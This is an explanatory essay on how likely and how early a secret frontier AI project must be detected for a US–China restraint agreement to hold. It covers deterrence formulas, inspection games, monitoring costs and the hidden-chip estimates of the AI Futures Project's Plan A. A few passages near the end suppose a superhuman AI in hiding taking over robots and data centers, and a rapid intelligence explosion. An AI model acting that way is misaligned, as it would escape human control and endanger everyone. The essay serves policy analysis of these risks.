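# How likely and how early a secret AI project must be detected for mutual restraint to hold

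## The agreement, the temptation to cheat and the condition for deterrence

A restraint agreement is a deal between rival states to pause or limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most proposals are for a deal between the United States and China. Both might want one, because a race leaves little time for safety work and a state that slows down alone loses its lead. But either could sign, stop work in public and continue in secret. Whether the deal lasts then depends on how likely the other side is to detect the secret project, and how soon.

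Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed in 2026, shows what such a deal might contain. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing equipment, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only at audited sites.

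No court or police force can make the two states keep their word, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by keeping it than by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic arms through such agreements, and nearly every country joined another, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each member. The gain from cheating may be much larger with AI than with ozone-depleting chemicals.

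### What each state stands to gain

We assume for now that neither of two such states can see what the other is doing. Mutual compliance is worth C to each state, and an open race is worth R. An unanswered breakout, in which a secret project gains a decisive advantage before the rival responds, is worth T (for temptation) to the state that breaks out. The state that keeps the agreement is left with S. In the hard case, T > C > R > S. The table gives an example, with the row state's payoff first in each cell.

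| | Rival complies | Rival advances in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **State advances in secret** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating brings each side 3 instead of 2 if its rival complies, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival cheats. So both cheat and get 0, although each would get 2 if both complied.

No detection would be needed if a secret lead were worth less than compliance, which could happen if racing were dangerous enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two powers that value both defeat and catastrophe at zero, and assumes that detected cheating sets off an unrestricted race. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation. If the chance of catastrophe is above one third, cheating is then worth less than complying, even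 for a state certain to beat its rival, since 1.5 × 2/3 is only 1. (This threshold follows from the paper's inequality; the general formula printed beside it, one divided by the value of winning, appears to be an error.) Aarne and Petrie doubt the extreme version of this result, because a state with a commanding lead could give up some of it to work on safety until cheating became attractive again. It would be unwise for an agreement to depend on both governments fearing a race enough to comply.

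### Why there is something to detect

Developing frontier AI requires physical equipment. Training a model means running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Inspectors can add up chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia.

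An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousand could do the same work in 1,000 days, so a cheater can use fewer chips for longer. This is partly why it matters how an agreement defines its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a compute threshold can refer to total FLOP or to processing speed in FLOP per second. Only a limit on total FLOP covers a small cluster that runs for years, but an inspector can check a limit on speed by counting chips.

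Chips need electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip, which is a conspicuous load for a building. But 10,000 is about one in 2,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that they report worldwide, so a state might hope that nobody would notice they were missing.

The work also takes money and people with rare skills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, few enough to track under an agreement. It also notes that a covert project might leave a substantial money trail.

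An agreement has to cover declared data centers as well as hidden sites. The same chips can serve customers, run safety research or train a stronger model, so a state could cheat by diverting part of a data center it had declared.

### How likely detection has to be

Now let the rival look. Write p for the detection probability, the chance that the rival finds the secret project in time to do something about it. If it does, it drops the agreement and resumes its own development, and the cheater gets the open race, R. If it does not, the cheater gets T. On average, then, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T. Compliance is at least as good when

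C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(T − R) ≥ T − C, and so

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

This is the basic condition for deterrence. With the values in the table (C = 2, R = 0, T = 3), the threshold detection probability is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or one third. At that probability, a cheater has a one-in-three chance of ending with 0 and a two-in-three chance of ending with 3, so the average payoff is 2, the same as for complying.

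The threshold is as low as one third because a cheater who fails ends up 2 worse off than under compliance, while one who succeeds ends up only 1 better off. The threshold is sensitive to these stakes. It would rise to two thirds if a breakout were worth 6 instead of 3. It would rise by the same amount if the breakout stayed at 3 but the open race were worth 1.5, because a cheater who expects to do well in a race has little to fear from starting one. If the race were worth −3, a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough.

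Nobody knows the real values. Gan, who builds a fuller model on the same ordering, does not calibrate the values of survival and strategic control because evidence is lacking. The two states may also value the outcomes differently, in which case the chance of detection has to exceed the higher of their two thresholds. Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught, so an excellent intelligence service whose abilities the other side underrates will catch cheaters without deterring them.

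S no longer appears in the formula, but the argument still depends on R being larger than S. A state that discovers a secret project gets R if it races and S if it doesn't, so it has reason to race, and the cheater has reason to expect that. The formula also assumes no punishment beyond the race itself. Sanctions or an attack on the hidden site would make discovery worse for the cheater and lower the threshold.

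The condition concerns the incentive to cheat. If the chance of detection is exactly one third, a state that cheats anyway will go undetected two times in three. A government that wants protection against a reckless or mistaken rival will therefore want a higher chance of detection than one that trusts its rival to weigh the risks correctly.

### How early detection has to come

The phrase "in time" hides a second condition. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months from its start to a breakout; that is its catch-up time. Suppose also that the other state needs two months after a finding to restore its position, by restarting data centers and reassembling research teams. That is its response time. The detection delay is the number of months from the start of the project to a finding solid enough to act on. For detection to be of use,

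detection delay + response time < catch-up time.

In the example, the finding must come within the response window of ten months, which is the catch-up time of twelve months minus the response time of two. A finding in month 9 leaves three months of warning time, so the state can complete its response with a month to spare. A finding in month 11 leaves only one month, which is too short for the response, so the rival wins even if the finding is accurate.

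Arms controllers have long thought this way. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment treated gathering information, judging the military importance of a violation and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

Since a finding may come in any month or never, the two conditions have to be joined. The usual device is a monthly detection rate, m. A rate of 0.05 means that in any short stretch of time the chance of a finding runs at about 5 percent a month, provided that none has come yet. The chance that the project survives w months without discovery is then e^(−mw), where e is the constant 2.718…, and the chance that the rival finds it within those months is

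p = 1 − e^(−mw).

For a rate of 0.05 per month and a window of ten months, p is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, slightly above the one-third threshold. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile, even though the average wait for a finding at this rate is 20 months, twice the length of the window.

The margin is sensitive to time. At the same rate, p falls below one third once the window is shorter than about 8.1 months, whether it shrinks because the secret project is faster or because the response is slower. A government that takes six months to restart instead of two has a window of six months and a detection probability of 26 percent. It could make up for the delay by searching harder, but it would need a rate of nearly 0.07. Shortening its response time might well be easier.

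A constant detection rate is a simplification, because a project may be easiest to spot during construction and chip delivery. The rate also includes only true findings that a government is prepared to act on, so it does not cover false alarms or how the government chooses to respond.

### Adding methods together

States would use several detection methods. Suppose a government studies satellite images, tracks chip sales and recruits informants, and each method independently has a detection rate of 0.05 per month. The rates add up to 0.15, so over ten months p is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the same answer, since each method has a 60.7 percent chance of missing the project over that period, and the chance that all three miss it is 22 percent.

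Similar arithmetic applies to spot checks. Aarne and Petrie consider inspectors who examine one finished chip in a thousand for tampering. If a state slips 1,000 altered chips into production, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

The 78 percent figure depends heavily on the methods being independent. If all three look for signs of a large building on the public power grid, a project in a tunnel with its own generators escapes every one of them, and the second and third methods add nothing to the first. The cheater will look for such a shared blind spot when choosing where to build, so it matters more than it would if secret projects were scattered at random and only a few landed in it.

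*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that a verification regime is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is. If a regime has a 78 percent chance of detecting most ways of cheating but a 10 percent chance of detecting one, a well-informed cheater faces 10 percent. With the example payoffs, cheating by that route is worth 2.7 and compliance is worth 2, which puts the agreement at risk. This is an approximation, because the route least likely to be detected may be so expensive or slow that the cheater prefers a riskier one, and a cheater might also spread small violations over several routes. Even so, anyone quoting a detection probability should say which kind of project it refers to.

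### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, the United States and China had no agreement in force to restrain frontier AI in early December 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to the more modest step of setting up a channel for AI-related incidents, with an AI dialogue to follow in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the meeting produced "no major breakthroughs".

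Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The agreement covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what either side may develop. In the interview in which he described it, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

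On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The proposal contains no pause, no limit on computing power and no procedure for finding a secret project, although independent checks on developers could be a first part of such a procedure.

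Burnham hopes the agreement will be signed at a summit in November 2027, but the American position makes that uncertain. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

Verification would take time to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include installing purpose-built hardware in data centers and setting up a facility that both sides trust. They add that states may not be able to agree at all unless they can check each other's compliance.

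## The view that a moderate chance of detection is enough

A restraint agreement can hold even if a secret project would probably go undetected, as the one-third threshold in the earlier example suggests. Gan writes that "deterrence does not require near-certain detection." Arms controllers have used this idea since the early 1960s, because inspectors cannot look everywhere.

### Inspection games

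An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may want to break a rule. The party times any violation with the inspector in mind, unlike in quality control, where faults occur by accident. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces the party to comply.

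*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, contains what was probably the first published game of this kind. In it, an inspector must decide how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also relies on the risk of detection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes the agency's aim as "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components, from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. These times correspond to the catch-up time of a secret AI project.

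A small example shows how little inspection may be needed. It follows a model by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus that Avenhaus and Krieger describe. A year has two periods, and the inspector can make one visit, at the end of either. The state decides in advance whether to cheat and in which period. The inspector catches a violation only by visiting at the end of the period in which it occurs. The state's payoff is 0 for complying, 1 for cheating undetected and −2 for cheating and being caught.

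Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose the period. Whichever period the state picks, it has an even chance of being caught, so cheating is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average, and the state complies. It would still comply if each visit revealed only 70 percent of violations. The overall chance of detection would then be 35 percent, and cheating would be worth 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05. The deterrence formula gives a threshold of (1 − 0)/(1 + 2), or one third, for this game.

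The inspector can choose the coin toss without knowing what cheating is worth to the state. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the same schedule is best against a state that intends to cheat and also deters one that can be deterred. Uncertainty about the stakes therefore affects how much inspection is enough more than how to schedule it.

The example assumes that the state cannot see when the visit takes place. In Dresher's game, the state can count the visits and cheat freely after the last one. The inspector's motives are also a problem, because an inspector who was sure of compliance would see no point in inspecting, and a state that knew this would cheat. In the game's solution, both sides act partly at random, so some cheating occurs.

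Michael Maschler found a way around this in 1966, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends it to repeated violations. The inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel whose odds the state can verify. The odds of inspection are the same as before, but the state now complies as long as any inspections remain. At those odds, the state is indifferent between cheating and complying, but the inspector could make complying the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number, so that the state could never be sure that none were left.

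These games assume the inspector knows where to go, which leaves out a large part of the AI problem. A state with an undeclared data center hides where the work happens as well as when. The games can show how much detection a government needs, but they give no reason to think it can achieve that much.

### The agreement game at the start of a pause

Gan applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI. One state proposes a level of monitoring, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the two race openly. If they agree, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. A state that discovers a secret project in time can restart its own program, and Gan sets the payoffs so that it would want to.

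The payoffs come from a few assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two states split control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each state then has these four values:

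- mutual compliance, C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- an unanswered breakout, T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- an open race, R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival breaks out, S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

All these numbers are illustrative.

With these values, the threshold detection probability is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. Since a project escapes discovery throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−mw), cheating does not pay if

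e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives the minimum rate:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

Gan assumes that at the start of the pause a secret project would need 12 months to catch up and that the other side could restart at once, so w is 12. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, and the minimum rate is 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate the average wait for a finding is 31 months, more than twice the length of the window. If a restart took two months, the window would be ten months and the minimum rate about 0.038. (Gan also finds that the window shrinks during the pause, so the requirement rises later.)

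The monitoring rate also has an upper bound, because monitoring costs money and both states have to agree to pay for it. Gan sets the price for each state at 27 per unit of m. Neither state will spend more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which is C − R = 1.5, so the highest rate they will agree to is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The minimum rate of 0.032 costs each state 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 in a race, so an agreement is possible. It would remain possible at the start of the pause if monitoring cost up to 47 per unit.

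The case is stronger if the cheater doubts its own project. Gan assumes that an undetected project always achieves a breakout, but a hidden team with fewer chips and colleagues might fail. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of success. If it fails unnoticed, the cheater still has half of the control, but it has paid for development and raised the risk of catastrophe, so by Gan's formulas it ends with 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6. An undetected project is then worth 2.72 on average instead of 3.2, and the threshold falls from 32 percent to 13 percent. This reduction does not apply to a government that overrates its scientists and so lacks this doubt.

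Some of Gan's simplifications make the required chance of detection look too high. Governments in the game care only about average payoffs, but one that disliked risk would be easier to deter, since compliance is the safer choice. Gan expects that repeated renewal of the agreement would also help, because each side would have more future cooperation to lose. Other simplifications make the requirement look too low. The game has no false findings of cheating, and a late finding hurts the cheater as much as an early one. If the cheater cared less about distant losses, deterrence would need more monitoring.

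Even monitoring above the minimum does not guarantee restraint. A state that pauses while its rival cheats gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it does not, which averages 0.73 at the minimum level of monitoring. If it cheats too, it gets 1.0. Two governments that each expect the other to cheat will therefore both cheat, and in Gan's game no finite amount of monitoring removes this outcome. Monitoring allows mutual restraint to last once both sides expect it, but something else has to create that expectation.

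### What if a breakout is worth much more?

The low threshold depends on valuing a breakout only slightly more than compliance, at 3.2 against 2.5. The 3.2 is the most doubtful number in the example, because a state that reached superintelligence alone might keep its advantage indefinitely, and its leaders might value that far more highly.

If a breakout is worth 10 and the other values stay the same, the threshold is (10 − 2.5)/(10 − 1), or 83 percent. Reaching it over 12 months takes 0.149 findings a month, nearly three times the 0.056 that the two states will pay for. At 0.056, the detection probability is 49 percent, which deters cheating only if a breakout is worth less than about 3.9. The agreement therefore fails even if the value of a breakout rises by less than a quarter.

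This is a harsh test, though, because it raises the value of full control but not the value of half of it. If control became more valuable in general, half of it would be worth more too. With full control worth 12.5 instead of 4, Gan's formulas give 10 for a breakout, 6.3 for compliance and 3.6 for a race, which puts the threshold at 57 percent. The necessary rate is 0.070, and the agreement survives because the states, which also have more to gain from cooperating, will pay for a rate of up to 0.103. The threshold never exceeds 70 percent in this version, however valuable control becomes.

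Much depends on whether a government thinks shared control is worth having. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity can get much of both with half the control. One that wants supremacy, or regards a rival's half as a mortal threat, is closer to the 83 percent case. The example doesn't show which kind of government is on the other side, and a negotiator who assumes the first kind may be badly wrong.

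The two states may also expect different outcomes from a race. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and less to lose from a race, and the chance of detection it must face rises from 32 to 43 percent. IAEA administrators had similar difficulty setting one detection probability for states with different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that the American statistician Carl Bennett accused them of "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

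### Deterrence and assurance

At the threshold of a 32 percent chance of detection, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Deterrence makes cheating unprofitable, but the other state may also want assurance, which here means that successful cheating is rare.

Assurance depends on both the chance that the rival cheats and the chance that it then succeeds. If a government thinks there is a one in 20 chance that its rival will cheat, a 68 percent success rate means a 3.4 percent risk of suffering a breakout. If it puts the chance of cheating at one in three, the risk is 23 percent. Deterrence makes cheating less likely, but it may fail against a rival that misjudges its chances or a faction that starts a project the leadership would have refused.

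Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, note that people often comply with regulations even though inspections are infrequent, which favors the optimistic view. In their laboratory experiment, participants moved between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on their record of compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. If governments behave similarly, cheating will not stop as soon as the detection probability passes the threshold, so an agreement should aim for a probability well above it. However, laboratory participants facing small fines are a weak guide to what a government would do with superintelligence at stake.

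A government that wants to limit the success rate of cheating to 5 percent, whatever its rival's motives, needs m = ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month. This is nearly eight times the minimum for deterrence. The table compares the requirements for a 12-month window, using Gan's price for monitoring.

| Aim | Detection probability | Findings per month | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
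| Deter cheating, breakout worth 3.2 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| Most the two states will pay for, with a breakout worth 3.2 | 49% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| Deter cheating, breakout worth 10, other values unchanged | 83% | 0.149 | 4.0 |
| Hold successful cheating to 5% | 95% | 0.250 | 6.7 |

The price is as uncertain as the payoffs. The states would pay for a 95 percent chance of detection only if the price fell from 27 a unit to about 6. That is conceivable, because both countries already run satellites and intelligence services for other purposes, so the agreement would have to cover only the extra cost. But Gan counts only resources, which leaves out the secrets a state gives away by letting inspectors in.

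More monitoring can also raise tension between states. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes between deterring violations through a credible threat of discovery and building confidence in a treaty by demonstrating compliance. It warns that a system designed to guarantee detection may pick up so much that ambiguities and suspicions overwhelm it. False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the models that Avenhaus and Krieger describe, they harm a state that has kept the rules, which makes keeping the rules less attractive.

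A government could also seek assurance by slowing down any secret project instead of searching harder for it. At 0.056 findings a month, the highest rate that the two states in Gan's example would accept, the chance that a project escapes discovery falls to 5 percent after about 54 months. If an agreement kept hidden projects so small that they needed four and a half years, plus the time for a response, to finish, it would provide both deterrence and assurance with a level of monitoring the parties would accept.

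## The view that hidden projects can be kept too small to win

The AI Futures Project wants to slow secret projects by keeping them short of chips. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China each expect the other to cheat, and some chips may well stay hidden. The group thinks an agreement can survive this because a project with about 1% of the world's computing capacity or less would take so long to win that the two countries could get what they wanted from the deal first.

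The scenario is a recommendation, and it assumes that the American government acts wisely. It assumes that other countries follow their own interests, including by cheating when that benefits them. The scenario's estimates of what China could hide therefore assume that the United States carries out the plan competently.

### From chip declarations to open research

Plan A starts with the supply of new chips. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Under the rules listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips.

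The two countries would then locate existing chips. Each would declare its computing infrastructure, and the other would check the declaration. Most chips sit in data centers the size of small towns or cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If a buyer left 10,000 chips out of its declaration, its figure would not match the seller's. This check is weaker for chips that were made and bought within one country before inspectors arrived, because that state could falsify both the buyer's and the seller's records.

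New training then stops for about six months in 2029. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, says declarations and physical inspections could enforce this ban without giving either side digital access to the other's machines. Existing models could stay in use. According to *Executive summary*, an outside outline of the plan, the parties would verify that declared chips only run finished models.

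During the next stage, both countries move their chips to licensed "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can install and check monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment could be ready in one to two years, somewhat sooner than the "few years" of serious effort that Harack and colleagues expect. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes locating American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them if it discovered cheating.

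Training resumes at the audited sites in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together. Forethought calculates from the plan's growth rates that declared computing capacity increases a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Nearly all research becomes public, including code and algorithms (the methods used to design and train models). The models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, stay secret.

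### How much could stay hidden

The main estimate comes from the group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by participants in forum discussions of the plan. The group sees an 80 percent chance that a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal would secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents against some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

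The table converts these figures using the 200 million total. The last column shows the result if the world's stock grows a hundredfold while the secret project acquires no more chips.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share at the start | Share after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 0.0075% |
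| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 0.014% |

Such figures depend on the authors' judgment of how many chips investigators could trace and how many a determined government could divert before the investigators started. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that 98.5 percent of existing chips are traceable and treats the other 1.5 percent as hidden, which is slightly worse than the high end of the interval. Both numbers are estimates. The authors call their model of secret projects a best guess, and say that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

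These projects are small only by the standards of 2029. The median of 1.5 million is about 7 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count today. Even the 500,000 chips in the scenario branch, running at 40 percent of full speed, could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 50 times as much as the training run in the earlier 10,000-chip example.

Other states' chips don't slow a secret project's training runs, but the project's share of all chips matters partly because of what happens after the project is detected. A state with a hundred times the cheater's capacity can restart its own program and overtake, provided the cheater isn't already too far ahead. A large declared stock of chips also keeps the frontier moving, so a secret project has more ground to make up. The advantage of a moving frontier disappears during the pause from 2035 to 2040, when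 the declared frontier stands still, and the number of hidden chips then matters more than their share.

The problem gets harder as technology improves. Astral Codex Ten warns that an AI that once took a city-sized data center to train may later need only as much hardware as a university has, and a few scattered computers would then be enough to break the agreement. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

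### The chance of finding the project later

The estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents does not account for the chance that the project is detected once it is under way. That could make a large difference, because a project that diverts chips unnoticed must still keep its building, power supply and staff secret for years.

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected even without new technology. It is more confident about 2040, by which time, in the scenario, lie detectors and methods for checking AI systems without exposing private data have made both sides very confident that no secret project exists. The group puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. Even then, the detectors would arrive too late to help with the first search for hidden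 chips.

The plan may not need a more precise probability of detection than "very likely." Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With Gan's numbers, the two states would accept the burden of achieving a 95 percent chance of detection once the response window reached about four and a half years. With a ten-year window, the same chance would require only 0.025 findings a month, at less than half the burden they would accept.

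This is the strongest part of the case, but it depends heavily on the window lasting a decade. Over two years, the same rate of 0.025 would give a 45 percent chance of detection, which might still deter a cautious government but would give its rival little assurance.

### Published algorithms help the cheater too

One reader in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion was baffled that a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The pause begins about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, and under open research the cheater can read nearly everything the declared laboratories discover.

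The group answered that computing capacity is a key driver of progress. In 2029, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have 0.5% of that capacity. But published algorithms would let the project do more with each chip, and the group concedes that much will leak.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects if research were open. If researchers instead worked inside a security boundary and only approved reports came out, it estimates that about 47 percent would still leak, mostly because researchers would go home with the ideas in their heads. To cut the figure to 14 percent, laboratories would have to stop researchers from leaving or communicating with the outside. The authors, who note that they are not security experts, describe all three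 numbers as very rough.

Openness therefore does less harm than it first appears to, because much of the research would leak anyway. Proponents of this view accept that harm because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects. If research is public, academics and rival companies can check whether a model is as safe as its developer claims. Many more people can also look for violations in the records of declared data centers.

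Their main reply is that Plan A would leave less to leak. Regulators would steer companies toward progress that comes from larger training runs, since a spy can steal an algorithm but not a hundred million chips. Some software advances, such as methods that work only at great scale or programs written for particular hardware, are also hard to use elsewhere. And the AI Futures Project calls it "a feature, not a bug" that a company that must publish its discoveries has less reason to invest in making them.

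The leak estimates show how much slowing this would take. A secret project gets the leaked share multiplied by the progress there is to leak. The estimated share is 67 percent under open research and 14 percent under the strictest secrecy. If algorithmic progress slowed to about a fifth of its former pace, open research would therefore give a cheater no more than the strictest secrecy would at full speed. To match the intermediate arrangement, progress would have to slow to 70 percent of its former pace.

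A critic in the forum doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The critic imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new technique and an understaffed American regulator that takes months to respond, by which time several other companies have copied the technique. If progress fell by half, open research would leak the equivalent of about 34 percent of full-speed progress, less than the 47 percent of the intermediate arrangement but well above 14 percent. This comparison favors openness, because regulators could also slow research under secrecy. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has acknowledged that transparency alone would not slow progress enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

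Even progress from scale can leak in the form of a finished model. Anyone who steals the weights gets the result of a huge training run without owning the chips, and the authors say that such a theft would greatly accelerate secret projects. The transparency plan would limit outgoing data from research sites to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would get out in under 12 days. Astral Codex Ten's claim that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades is true only of models that take up hundreds of terabytes. The main protection for the trillion-weight model would be another rule, which requires a public copy of all outgoing data so that others can look for hidden weights.

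A more basic disagreement is over how much computing power superintelligence requires. Another forum critic expects researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. If that happened, 500,000 hidden chips would be plenty, and Plan A would have given the cheater the algorithm. A different participant argues that this is unlikely because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Keeping the algorithm secret would not solve the problem if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposes, because both governments would then know it, and they are the parties best able to hide chips.

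### The danger in the declared stock

The growth that makes hidden chips less important also makes cheating with declared chips more dangerous. Forethought compares the declared stock to dry tinder because cheaters could use it to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

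Detecting a project at a hidden site in year three may be soon enough to stop it, but if a state seizes much of its declared capacity, detection after several days may be too late. The same small error rate in monitoring also leaves more chips unaccounted for as the world's total grows. If the world had 20 billion H100-equivalents and auditors lost track of what one in a thousand was doing, 20 million would be free for forbidden work, 40 times as many as the secret project has in the scenario branch. A well-informed cheater might then prefer a declared site to a hidden one. Keeping hidden projects relatively small protects against that cheater only if data-center monitoring is both very accurate and very fast.

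Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, at least at first, of banning growth in chips and allowing slow progress in software. That would leave less declared capacity to seize. Governments could also permit more chips later, but would find it hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. However, this approach would help hidden projects, because software, unlike chips, can leak to them. Forethought suggests better security and software that runs poorly on the cheater's hardware as partial remedies, and is unsure which approach is safer overall.

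### Hidden chips in a world that has shut its chip industry down

Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious option, possibly better than its own plan, but thinks secret projects would matter more under that option. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A because it would have one chip for every 2,000 in the world in 2029. It might gain much more in a world that had given up its other AI chips. The group imagines that by 2040 such a project has spent a decade improving its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and is only a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over a restart drag on.

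The critic who proposed dismantling the industry is less worried. The critic estimates that espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of exposing such a project, and that most of its chips would probably fail after about five years of use, with no factory to make replacements. A superhuman AI in hiding would also find fewer robots and data centers to take over than in Plan A, and building its own would attract attention. The AI Futures Project does not think the answer is obvious.

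Dismantling the industry would, however, remove one of the responses that deterrence has so far relied on, which is restarting research to catch up with a secret project. The same critic expects that rebuilding the chip supply and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. If a secret project needed only a few years to succeed, even a state that detected it at the start could not catch up in time and would have to stop the project directly.

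## The view that limits must leave a long warning time

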